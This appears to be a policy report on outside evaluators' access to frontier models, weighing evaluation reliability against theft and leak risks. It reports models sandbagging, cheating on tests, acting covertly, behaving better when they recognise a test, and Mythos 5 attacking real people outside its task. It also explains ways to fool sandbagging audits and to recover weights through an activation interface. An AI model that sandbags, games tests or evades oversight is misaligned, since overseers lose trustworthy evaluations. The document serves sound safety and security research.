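The standard and helpful-only versions of a model can behave very differently, so testers can't assume that one behaves like the other. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* covers 24 simulated environments that tempt a model to act covertly, for instance by falsifying measurements so that a regulator won't close an organisation down. The standard GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.46 percent of runs and the helpful-only version in 28.36 percent. The test measured propensity rather than ability. Helpful-only training may change a model's character as well as its willingness to answer, so the result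 doesn't show that the public GPT-5 has a hidden tendency to deceive.

A model that refuses to answer a question still has the knowledge. Developers can also try to remove the knowledge by "unlearning", further training meant to make a model worse at one subject without affecting its other abilities. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to the hazardous-biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used eight checkpoints from each method and one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

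They then tried to get the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five searched for a prompt that would draw it out. Once someone has found such a prompt, others can use it with only ordinary input access. The other six attacks tampered with the model's activations or weights, which needs much deeper access. They scored the attacks by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. These are some of the results, using the best checkpoint for each method.

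| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompting would have concluded that the model with representation rerouting did little better than guessing. Tampering restored its performance almost to the original level. Tamper attack resistance withstood tampering best, but it left the model hardly able to write fluent text.

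Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, even though it used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the best model's score by more than 25 percentage points. That is hardly enough training to teach a model a subject from scratch, so the models must still have had most of the knowledge. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also contributed prompt attacks, which most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models.

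This is the clearest evidence that shallow access causes false negatives, and it bears directly on theft because a thief with the weights can quickly run 16 steps of fine-tuning. Deeper access helped where a capability had been suppressed. On the original model, where nothing had been suppressed, the best prompt did slightly better than the best tampering, as the top row of the table shows. Che and colleagues also tested only versions of one small model, and a frontier model may behave differently. They repeated the comparison on nine versions that other developers had tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts.

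### Models that underperform on purpose

A sandbagging model would hide its ability itself, and might do so only during tests, whereas unlearning is done by a developer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model. Some scored at least ten points lower on a test unless the prompt contained a password. The rest did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, which the red team added to confuse the evaluators.

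A blue team of the same size spent 160 person-hours on the five models. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's activations. The team judged one model out of five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked answers from a stronger model. This time it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still judged only two out of five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

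Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out a model's full ability than at showing which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score was not reliable evidence of sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a dangerous-capability test, because the evaluator mostly needs to know how well the model can perform and can find that out without determining whether it had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging.

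Fine-tuning a model to restore its hidden performance requires someone to supply correct answers from the same kind of task, because fine-tuning on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging failed to restore it. Supplying answers is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for open-ended tasks in weapons biology, where the evaluator may not know a correct answer and may not want to write one down. Taylor and colleagues add that a password lock may be easier to break than underperformance that a model develops on its own.

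The probes detected deception by one sandbagging model on many tasks, revealing more than transcripts did, but double negatives triggered false alarms. Token probabilities would not have exposed a careful sandbagging model either. The red team found that training such a model to copy a weaker model's probabilities, as well as its answers, helped fool investigators who worked only from outputs.

Cruder sandbagging is easier to spot. In a trial round where the red team made only a token effort, prompting the models and reading transcripts caught all but one sandbagger. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly on multiple-choice questions, favoured answers in a particular position on the list. An evaluator can catch this by shuffling the options and checking whether the model still favours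 that position. The paper acknowledges that a cleverer model could imitate a normal pattern of answers.

It isn't clear how much real models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without encouragement. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sandbag when prompted but that AISI had no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. Apollo Research did see GPT-5 sandbag in some scenarios to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. So far the evidence comes largely from models that researchers trained or told to underperform, or put in situations that rewarded it. A security team that wants a worst-case figure should still ask for fine-tuning before it trusts a low score, at least if the model is capable enough to infer the test's purpose.

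### What written reasoning adds

Reading a model's reasoning can change how evaluators interpret its score. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an AI monitor read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and it revealed many cases of cheating. A separate METR experiment suggests why the method works. METR gave models clues to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text.

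Finding no sandbagging in a model's written reasoning is reassuring only if the lab hasn't trained the model, deliberately or not, to leave certain thoughts out. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning but called its evidence weak. It relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it hadn't verified, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise misaligned reasoning.

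Cheating produces the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts.

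METR had the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions, but still didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. Better access to the model wouldn't have helped much, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on and information the lab had.

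AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking ability. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI caught the cheating it reports by reviewing what the models did as well as what they wrote, and an evaluator with ordinary query access can do at least part of that.

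Labs have shared their models' reasoning unevenly. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of its analysis because it couldn't see their full reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and had the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

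Reading a model's written reasoning is probably becoming less useful. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models with better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some later training also gives models more control over what they write. The OpenAI researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are already weakening. This strengthens IAPS's case for letting evaluators look inside the model.

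### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the strongest claim for deeper access. Because some models behave better when they recognise a test, Apollo Research concludes that when evaluators can only query a model, they must assume that it always recognises the test and that this materially affects the result.

Its best evidence is an experiment with OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In the reverse experiment, which had a higher starting rate, adding such passages lowered covert actions from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results show that these passages caused the model to act covertly less often. Few outsiders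 have the access needed to run such an experiment.

An evaluator who only reads a model's reasoning can misjudge whether the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in runs where it recognised an alignment test, and the launch document presented this as a sign that the recognition caused the better behaviour. Apollo Research then reran the analysis with better grading and found that the pattern came from differences between environments. Within most environments, recognising the test had no consistent relationship with covert actions, and Apollo withdrew the claim.

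A model's activations show more awareness of testing than its text does. Anthropic's probes found unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 percent, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8 percent of cases. For Mythos 5.2, the company used a different method, in which an investigator inspects the model's internals and a judge model scores the findings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, this method linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, outsiders can't tell how much to discount a good result.

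Researchers can measure the effect by steering the model, which means altering its activations while it runs to reduce its awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which steering made the model worse at telling tests from real use and somewhat less accurate in general. That loss of accuracy is tolerable in a test of honesty, but in a capability test it could lower the score and create a new false negative.

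Testing an earlier checkpoint may not avoid the problem of models recognising tests either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares checkpoints of Olmo, an open model. The ability to recognise tests was already present after pretraining, grew when the developers fine-tuned the model on examples, and then stayed about level. Early checkpoints are still useful for debugging the test. METR looked through failed runs by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

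Apollo Research's claim is too strong for effects that queries alone can measure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also can't show how often the model, without the line, already behaved well because it suspected a test. Still, it found a large effect in Fable 5.2 without access to the model's internals.

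In other cases, the model recognizes a test from a clue that the lab could remove without giving evaluators deeper access to the model. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* describes tests by the company Andon Labs that simulated a business in August 2026. OpenAI's API gave the model the real date, which was in September 2025, and the model worked out that it was in a simulation. A setting that let evaluators choose the date would have removed that clue.

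A model's awareness that it is being tested also casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. The model can hide an ability, but it can't fake one except by cheating. If it completes a dangerous task under proper supervision, the evaluator knows it has the ability without examining its activations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about misconduct in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They studied an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its assigned task during an AISI test. In replays, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes nothing is real.

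Deeper access therefore helps most when a capable model gets a clean result, which is also the result a lab would most like to rely on. Even then the help is partial, because researchers can detect some unspoken awareness of being tested and suppress some of it, but cannot confirm that they found it all. Most of the measured effects also concern what a model tends to do, and it remains largely unknown how much awareness lowers scores on tests of dangerous ability.

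### What a short window costs

Time is also a form of access, and evaluators have often had little of it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The 160 person-hours in the sandbagging contest equal about one working week for four people. The team had prepared most of its methods in advance and still got four models out of five wrong.

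Extra time mainly lets evaluators correct mistakes in the test itself. Apollo Research took a second look at GPT-5 after the launch document had been published with the original finding. In one coding environment, a stricter definition of deception lowered the rate of covert action from 57 to 2.1 percent. Finding cases where a model cheated is also slow, because AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. It warns that pressure to keep pace with releases may make such checks difficult. A longer testing period exposes none of the model's internals, but it takes up lab staff time and can disrupt a release, according to Charnock and colleagues.

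More time wouldn't have solved every problem. According to Anthropic's account of the outside testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Ivanov writes that Apollo cited the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess alignment. Anthropic suppressed some of that awareness in its own tests of the same model. Apollo has since asked labs that use a tool for this internally to give their outside evaluators something equivalent.

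## How evaluator access adds to the risk of theft and leaks

When a lab gives outside testers a fine-tuning interface, or two more weeks with an unfiltered model, it also gives attackers another possible route to that model. Nobody has measured how much this adds to the risk. The available evidence is expert ratings and a few public cases, most of which did not start with an evaluator.

### Seven ways access can go wrong

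Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories.

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the lab trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
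- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets the unaltered model to ignore its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake leaves sensitive material in the open, without any attack.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains an evaluator's password or key.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays active after the work has ended, and someone exploits it.

They add an eighth heading, weaponisation, for the real-world harm that someone might then do with the model.

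A real attack would probably involve several of these. Someone who steals an evaluator's key could use it for months if nobody cancels it, and train a copy of the model on the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues therefore treat stolen credentials and lingering access as problems that make all the others worse, whatever kind of access the evaluator has.

They also distinguish jailbreaks, which last only until the session ends, from manipulation, which changes the model and so affects everyone who later uses that copy.

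### Which kinds of access rate worst

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of these risks. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Medium means the access helps the attacker but isn't the main means of attack, and low means it contributes little or only indirectly. They left some combinations unrated.

| What the evaluator can reach | High | Medium | Low |
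|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, reading | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credentials | |
| Model internals, writing | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | |
| Configuration | | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
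| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and test environment | Persistence | Jailbreak | |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

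Write access has four high ratings, more than any other kind of access. Hurel and colleagues rank it worst because it lets an adversary tamper directly with the model's behaviour. Someone who can change the weights can remove the model's refusals or insert a backdoor, and can keep making changes for as long as the access lasts.

Write access, though, is only a medium risk for theft. A thief needs to read the weights, so a lab that mainly fears having them copied should worry more about read access.

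The high ratings for write access are a problem for evaluators because write access includes fine-tuning. In experiments by Che and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning did more than prompting to bring out abilities that a model had suppressed or was hiding. But the ratings cover very different arrangements. An evaluator might send training examples to a service that adjusts a separate copy of the model on the lab's servers, or might have full control of the weights. The risk of manipulation is small in the first arrangement, because the lab can delete the altered copy after the test and the changes reach the public only if the lab releases that copy by mistake. The remaining risk is that someone else gets to use a copy without refusals. How likely that is depends on how the lab builds the interface.

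A combination with no rating may still be unsafe. Hurel and colleagues give no credential rating for access to the tools and test environment, but that access includes the keys that let a program query the model, and elsewhere in the paper they list stolen credentials among its risks.

The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues based them on published research, reported incidents and consultation with experts, 39 of whom contributed to the paper as a whole. They call some of the threats hypothetical and say the ratings could change. Google supported the project, and a developer could benefit from a finding that deep access is dangerous. However, the paper argues for more outside testing and shows no obvious sign of bias in that direction.

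### What insiders, customers and hackers caused

Hurel and colleagues illustrate each category with real events, but caution that these don't necessarily involve evaluators, and most don't. The insider example is a 2025 indictment in which US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputers. The same year, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large numbers of automated queries, which requires only a customer's access.

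Two other examples involve suppliers. A contractor working for Anthropic left a publicly accessible folder online with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. The contractor was doing data work rather than testing, and there is no evidence that anyone misused the folder. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that hackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that businesses connect to their customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. An evaluator, like any other trusted supplier, could be hacked in the same way.

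Researchers can also extract secrets through a public interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. An evaluator who asks for detailed token probabilities wants some of the information that made such attacks possible. A lab can reasonably give this information to a few vetted people while withholding it from the public, but it should then treat their API keys as more sensitive than a customer's.

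### What happened when labs let outsiders in

The best-known leak from a group of approved outsiders was of LLaMA, a model Meta distributed to outside researchers in February 2023. The model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection. The label fits Meta's part, though whoever uploaded the files presumably did so on purpose.

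The LLaMA leak is good evidence against sending weights to many people, but much weaker evidence against letting evaluators work through an API, because those evaluators have no weights file to upload.

In a more recent case, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that works on AI training.

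Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg based its account on one unnamed person and documents, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration makes it likely that the group could use the model, but how they got in is less certain.

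If that account is right, the group exploited weaknesses at two different companies, because it needed both the contractor's credentials and the Mercor data. The person whose credentials were used was also a member of the group, so this was misuse by a trusted outsider, and a stronger password wouldn't have prevented it. The group reportedly wasn't using the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story came out, a problem that Hurel and colleagues call access persistence.

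### A stolen key and a sustained attack at METR

METR has published the most detailed account of attacks on an evaluator. METR (2026) describes two incidents, both of which it considers near misses.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a cloud server rented through a personal account. The researcher had put the server on the internet behind a login page. An AI model had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, so anyone could get in for several days. METR suspects the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for hastily built AI projects that might hold valuable keys.

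The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets a program use a model and charges the use to an account. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

METR took so long to notice partly because evaluators use models heavily. Its staff were used to large experiments and to spurious error messages about usage limits, not everyone could see rejected requests on its dashboard, and the key had no spending cap. An evaluator's spending can jump a hundredfold whenever a new model arrives for testing, which makes it harder to detect stolen credentials by watching for unusual use, a standard defence.

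The second incident began in early May, when somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried passwords leaked from other sites, and sent deceptive messages to staff.

During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through the website where it publishes transcripts. The queries should have reached only public data, but a bug also made unpublished data accessible. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model output in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid them a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or obtained any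 non-public data.

METR may have been lucky in May. After the warning, it took down nearly all its public services, including the entry point, then restored the entry point a few days later without having noticed the bug. In March, by contrast, the deliberate separation of the researcher's work from the sensitive projects limited the damage. If the stolen key had been for an unreleased model without refusals, the attacker could have used that model for three weeks.

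METR wrote this account about itself, showed it to several AI companies before publication, and made minor wording changes. Calif, a security firm that METR employs, checked the findings on the March incident. The account is fairly credible because it is unflattering to METR.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights or a lab's training secrets through an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities. This is only mildly reassuring. Hurel and colleagues point out that no comprehensive system exists for reporting such incidents publicly. A lab or evaluator that suffered a serious loss would also have reasons to keep quiet. The record also excludes harm that models themselves cause when they get out of a test, such as the attacks on three organisations in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

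### Secrets that are small enough to remember

The cases above mostly concern files and keys, which a lab can lock up or cancel, but algorithmic insights are harder to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's work on weights to cover such insights, identify 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including three that could leak an insight but not a terabyte of weights: former employees, shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen over their shoulder), and elicitation in the intelligence sense (drawing information out of a person in conversation).

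They name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect:

- how large and complicated it is;
- how many people need it for their work;
- where it is kept, whether in code, in documents or only in someone's head;
- whether outsiders can infer it from the way the finished model behaves.

A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. This mechanism changed the whole field, and someone could reveal it during a phone call or at a party.

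Stolen weights and stolen training methods also help different people. Weights are immediately useful to anyone with enough computing power to run the model. A training method can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards, but it is useful only to those who have the computing power, data and engineers to train frontier models, or who can sell it to someone who does. Stolen methods are therefore most valuable to a rival lab or a state, while stolen weights could also help a small group that wants to cause harm.

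The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several of these attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, namely exposed credentials, configuration mistakes and risks from former employees. METR's exposed server in March fits the first two. The ratings are the professional opinions of 20 experts, half of whom contributed remotely, rather than counts of real incidents.

How much an evaluator learns about a lab's methods depends on what the lab tells them. Answers to queries reveal little, and Hurel and colleagues rate query access as low risk for capability reconstruction. They rate training data as high risk, because a model's training methods and data are most of what a rival would need to copy it. White-box access would give evaluators some of this information, which would help them interpret a low score but could also help a rival copy the model if it leaked.

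### What evaluators may carry between rivals

An evaluator that works with several labs also learns things that each lab would like to know about the others. METR has read the raw reasoning of the most capable internal models at four competing companies. It puts information about model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four categories of company data.

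Evaluators can leak such knowledge without handing over a document. Suppose an evaluator has seen one lab's unreleased model complete a difficult task, and someone at a second lab asks whether the task is feasible yet. If the evaluator answers with a confident "yes", the second lab learns that the problem is solvable, which may be the most useful thing it could learn. Evaluators can also give something away by asking a question they would only have thought of after seeing how another lab works.

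METR has rules to keep its staff from revealing confidential information through what they say about labs. Staff may comment on a lab only from public information, and must say that they are doing so. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a certain kind of task. Except in official communications, they should avoid saying that no lab is close to some ability, because a listener would assume that they had seen the unreleased models. METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge. It warns them against confirming that they lack access to a model, because if they always deny access when they have none, people will assume they have it when they stay silent.

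Hurel and colleagues suggest contract terms that bar evaluators from using a developer's intellectual property to compete with it, and from recording a model's answers in a way that would help someone distil it. Such terms can deter an evaluator from passing on notes, but its employees may still remember the developer's ideas when they change jobs. Dividing the work among several auditors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would limit what any one of them could take to a rival.

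None of the public cases described here involves an evaluator carrying one lab's methods to another. But such a leak would be very hard to detect, because the second lab might appear to have discovered the methods independently.

### How much a few more people add

A rough calculation helps to put the number of evaluators in proportion. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given person in a year, whether by tricking, bribing or hacking them. If everyone with access has the same risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise among *n* people is

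1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.05 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. A lab with 500 insiders then has a yearly risk of about 22.1 percent, and adding six evaluators raises it to 22.4 percent. A lab that has cut the number of insiders to 20 has a yearly risk of about 1.0 percent, and the same six evaluators raise it to 1.3 percent, nearly a third more.

This explains why a strict security team may object to a handful of outsiders when a relaxed one hardly notices them. But the evaluators add between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a compromise in both cases. They add slightly more in the small lab only because it is less likely that someone else there has already been compromised. The increase in percentage points is the right measure for weighing a theft against an undetected danger. In the earlier example, which used invented figures for a model with known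 dangerous abilities, deeper access was worth having if it raised the chance of theft by less than half a percentage point. Six evaluators would stay within that limit even if every compromise led to a theft.

The added risk is larger if many more outsiders get access. The forum contributor who suggested one outsider for every five employees expected little added risk. For a lab with 500 insiders, that ratio would mean 100 outsiders, and the yearly risk would rise from 22.1 to 25.9 percent.

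The assumption that evaluators and insiders pose equal risk is probably wrong, but either group could pose more. Evaluators often use their employer's computers and networks, which the lab can't monitor. Those known to have access to unreleased models may also attract attackers, as METR found in May. If each evaluator were ten times as likely as an insider to be compromised, six of them would raise the risk from 22.1 to 24.4 percent in the large lab and from 1.0 to 3.9 percent in the small one. But an evaluator with an API key can lose much less than an engineer who can copy the weights, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

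The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because six people at one organisation share a login system, a database and a set of habits, and a single mistake can expose all their work. If the same attack tends to compromise all six, then for a given risk per person there will be fewer incidents than the formula predicts, but each will be worse. A shared system can also fail without any individual being compromised, as when a bug in METR's database exposed test data from several projects to anyone who found it.

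The illustrative 0.05 percent may also be too low. For a team of six, it implies one compromise in more than 300 years, yet METR lost a key in March 2026 and came under sustained attack in May. METR has more than six people with keys of some kind, and one bad year at one organisation isn't enough to estimate a rate. Still, anyone who uses a figure this small for evaluators should explain why. The calculation is most useful for showing that the number of evaluators matters less than how exposed each one is and how much they can access, and evaluators can reduce both.

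### How METR protects its access

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover unreleased models, relationships with labs, policy work and funding. Staff put each level's label at the front of document titles and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. Software stops people from sharing a document outside METR unless they have marked it for sharing.

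METR limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it. Only they can query the model and see its answers, and they use a private copy of METR's testing software that other staff can't open. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as "the playful-panda lab". They are expected to use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, so that they don't have to judge each time who is listening.

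Much of the policy deals with small slips. METR warns staff about meeting titles that appear on screens outside conference rooms, and about rooms that aren't soundproof. New employees practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training, and METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards. These are sensible responses to the kind of leak that worries Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because disk encryption can't stop someone from revealing a secret in conversation.

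METR's technical measures are mostly standard for a careful company. Staff log in with phishing-resistant methods from approved devices, only approved programs run on METR's computers, and a central system collects logs and raises alerts. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing feedback from outside experts. These measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security audit that checks whether controls are suitably designed on a given date but not whether people follow them over time.

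METR described these arrangements as they stood on 17 February 2026, and later incidents tested them. In March, the controls on approved devices didn't prevent the theft of a METR key, because a researcher had put it on a personal server that those controls didn't cover. The stolen key gave access only to public models, because METR had restricted sensitive access to the people who needed it. In May, METR failed to keep sensitive data separate when sensitive output ended up in a database meant for ordinary data.

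METR has since tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on other people's infrastructure, and now requires a security review before any researcher puts an application online. It has added spending alerts where it can, made its credentials expire sooner, and moved its public website off its internal systems. It has also hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. A university group that wants to test one model for a month, without METR's contacts and reputation, probably can't do all this and would need the lab or someone else to provide the secure equipment.

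Hurel and colleagues propose that labs assess an evaluator's security before granting access, require prompt notice of any breach, and issue credentials that expire automatically. They make the lab responsible, alone or jointly with the evaluator, for every control on their list. That seems right given the stolen key, because METR could not set a spending limit on it, and a limit would have stopped the theft long before it reached $600,000.

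Separating projects makes errors in an evaluation harder to catch. If only the researchers on an evaluation can read the model's answers, fewer colleagues can spot a broken task or question a surprising score. METR has found errors of both kinds by rereading transcripts. An evaluator could give one or two reviewers from outside the project access for a few days, which would slightly increase the risk of theft or leaks but give the lab more reason to trust the result.

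## Technical ways to test a model without exposing it

An evaluator can run most tests without a copy of the model, so a lab can keep the weights on its own machines and let the evaluator work on them remotely. Engineers mostly know how to set this up. Hiding the evaluator's questions from the lab is harder, and published trials have used models far smaller than frontier ones. None of these methods affects what an evaluator remembers afterwards.

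### Interfaces that keep the weights on the lab's servers

Structured access lets an evaluator perform permitted operations on a model through a controlled interface, without receiving its weights. To fine-tune the model, the evaluator uploads training examples, and the lab's software trains a separate copy on them. The evaluator queries that copy, and the lab deletes it at the end. To study the model's internals, the evaluator might submit a probe, which the lab's software runs on the activations before returning the score. Charnock and colleagues think such interfaces can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the weights. They also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each user did.

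A careless interface could still give the weights away. Suppose an evaluator can read the numbers that enter one of the model's matrices and the numbers that come out. If *X* holds the inputs, with one row per token, and *Y* holds the outputs, then *Y* = *XW*, where *W* is the secret matrix. With as many independent rows of *X* as *W* has rows, the evaluator can solve for it:

*W* = *X*⁻¹*Y*.

Copying a matrix with 16,000 rows takes about 16,000 tokens, or some 12,000 words of text. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact. Someone who did this for every matrix would copy the model without opening the weights file. An interface that returns only a probe's score for each token reveals much less.

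A lab can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Rinberg, who has since worked on cryptographic proofs at Anthropic, reports that the company has adopted such upload limits. They work because weights take up far more data than text. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy two terabytes of weights, while an evaluator could receive roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. Raw activations are much larger than text. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer produces 3.2 megabytes of activations per token, which would take 32 seconds to send. An evaluator therefore has to analyse the activations on the lab's side and take out only the results, which is also safer.

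These interfaces need little extra computing but a lot of engineering. Charnock and colleagues warn that labs may not have people with the right experience, or may not be able to spare them, and they recommend a dedicated liaison for each evaluation. Labs have already run fine-tuning services on large commercial models, but white-box interfaces are less proven.

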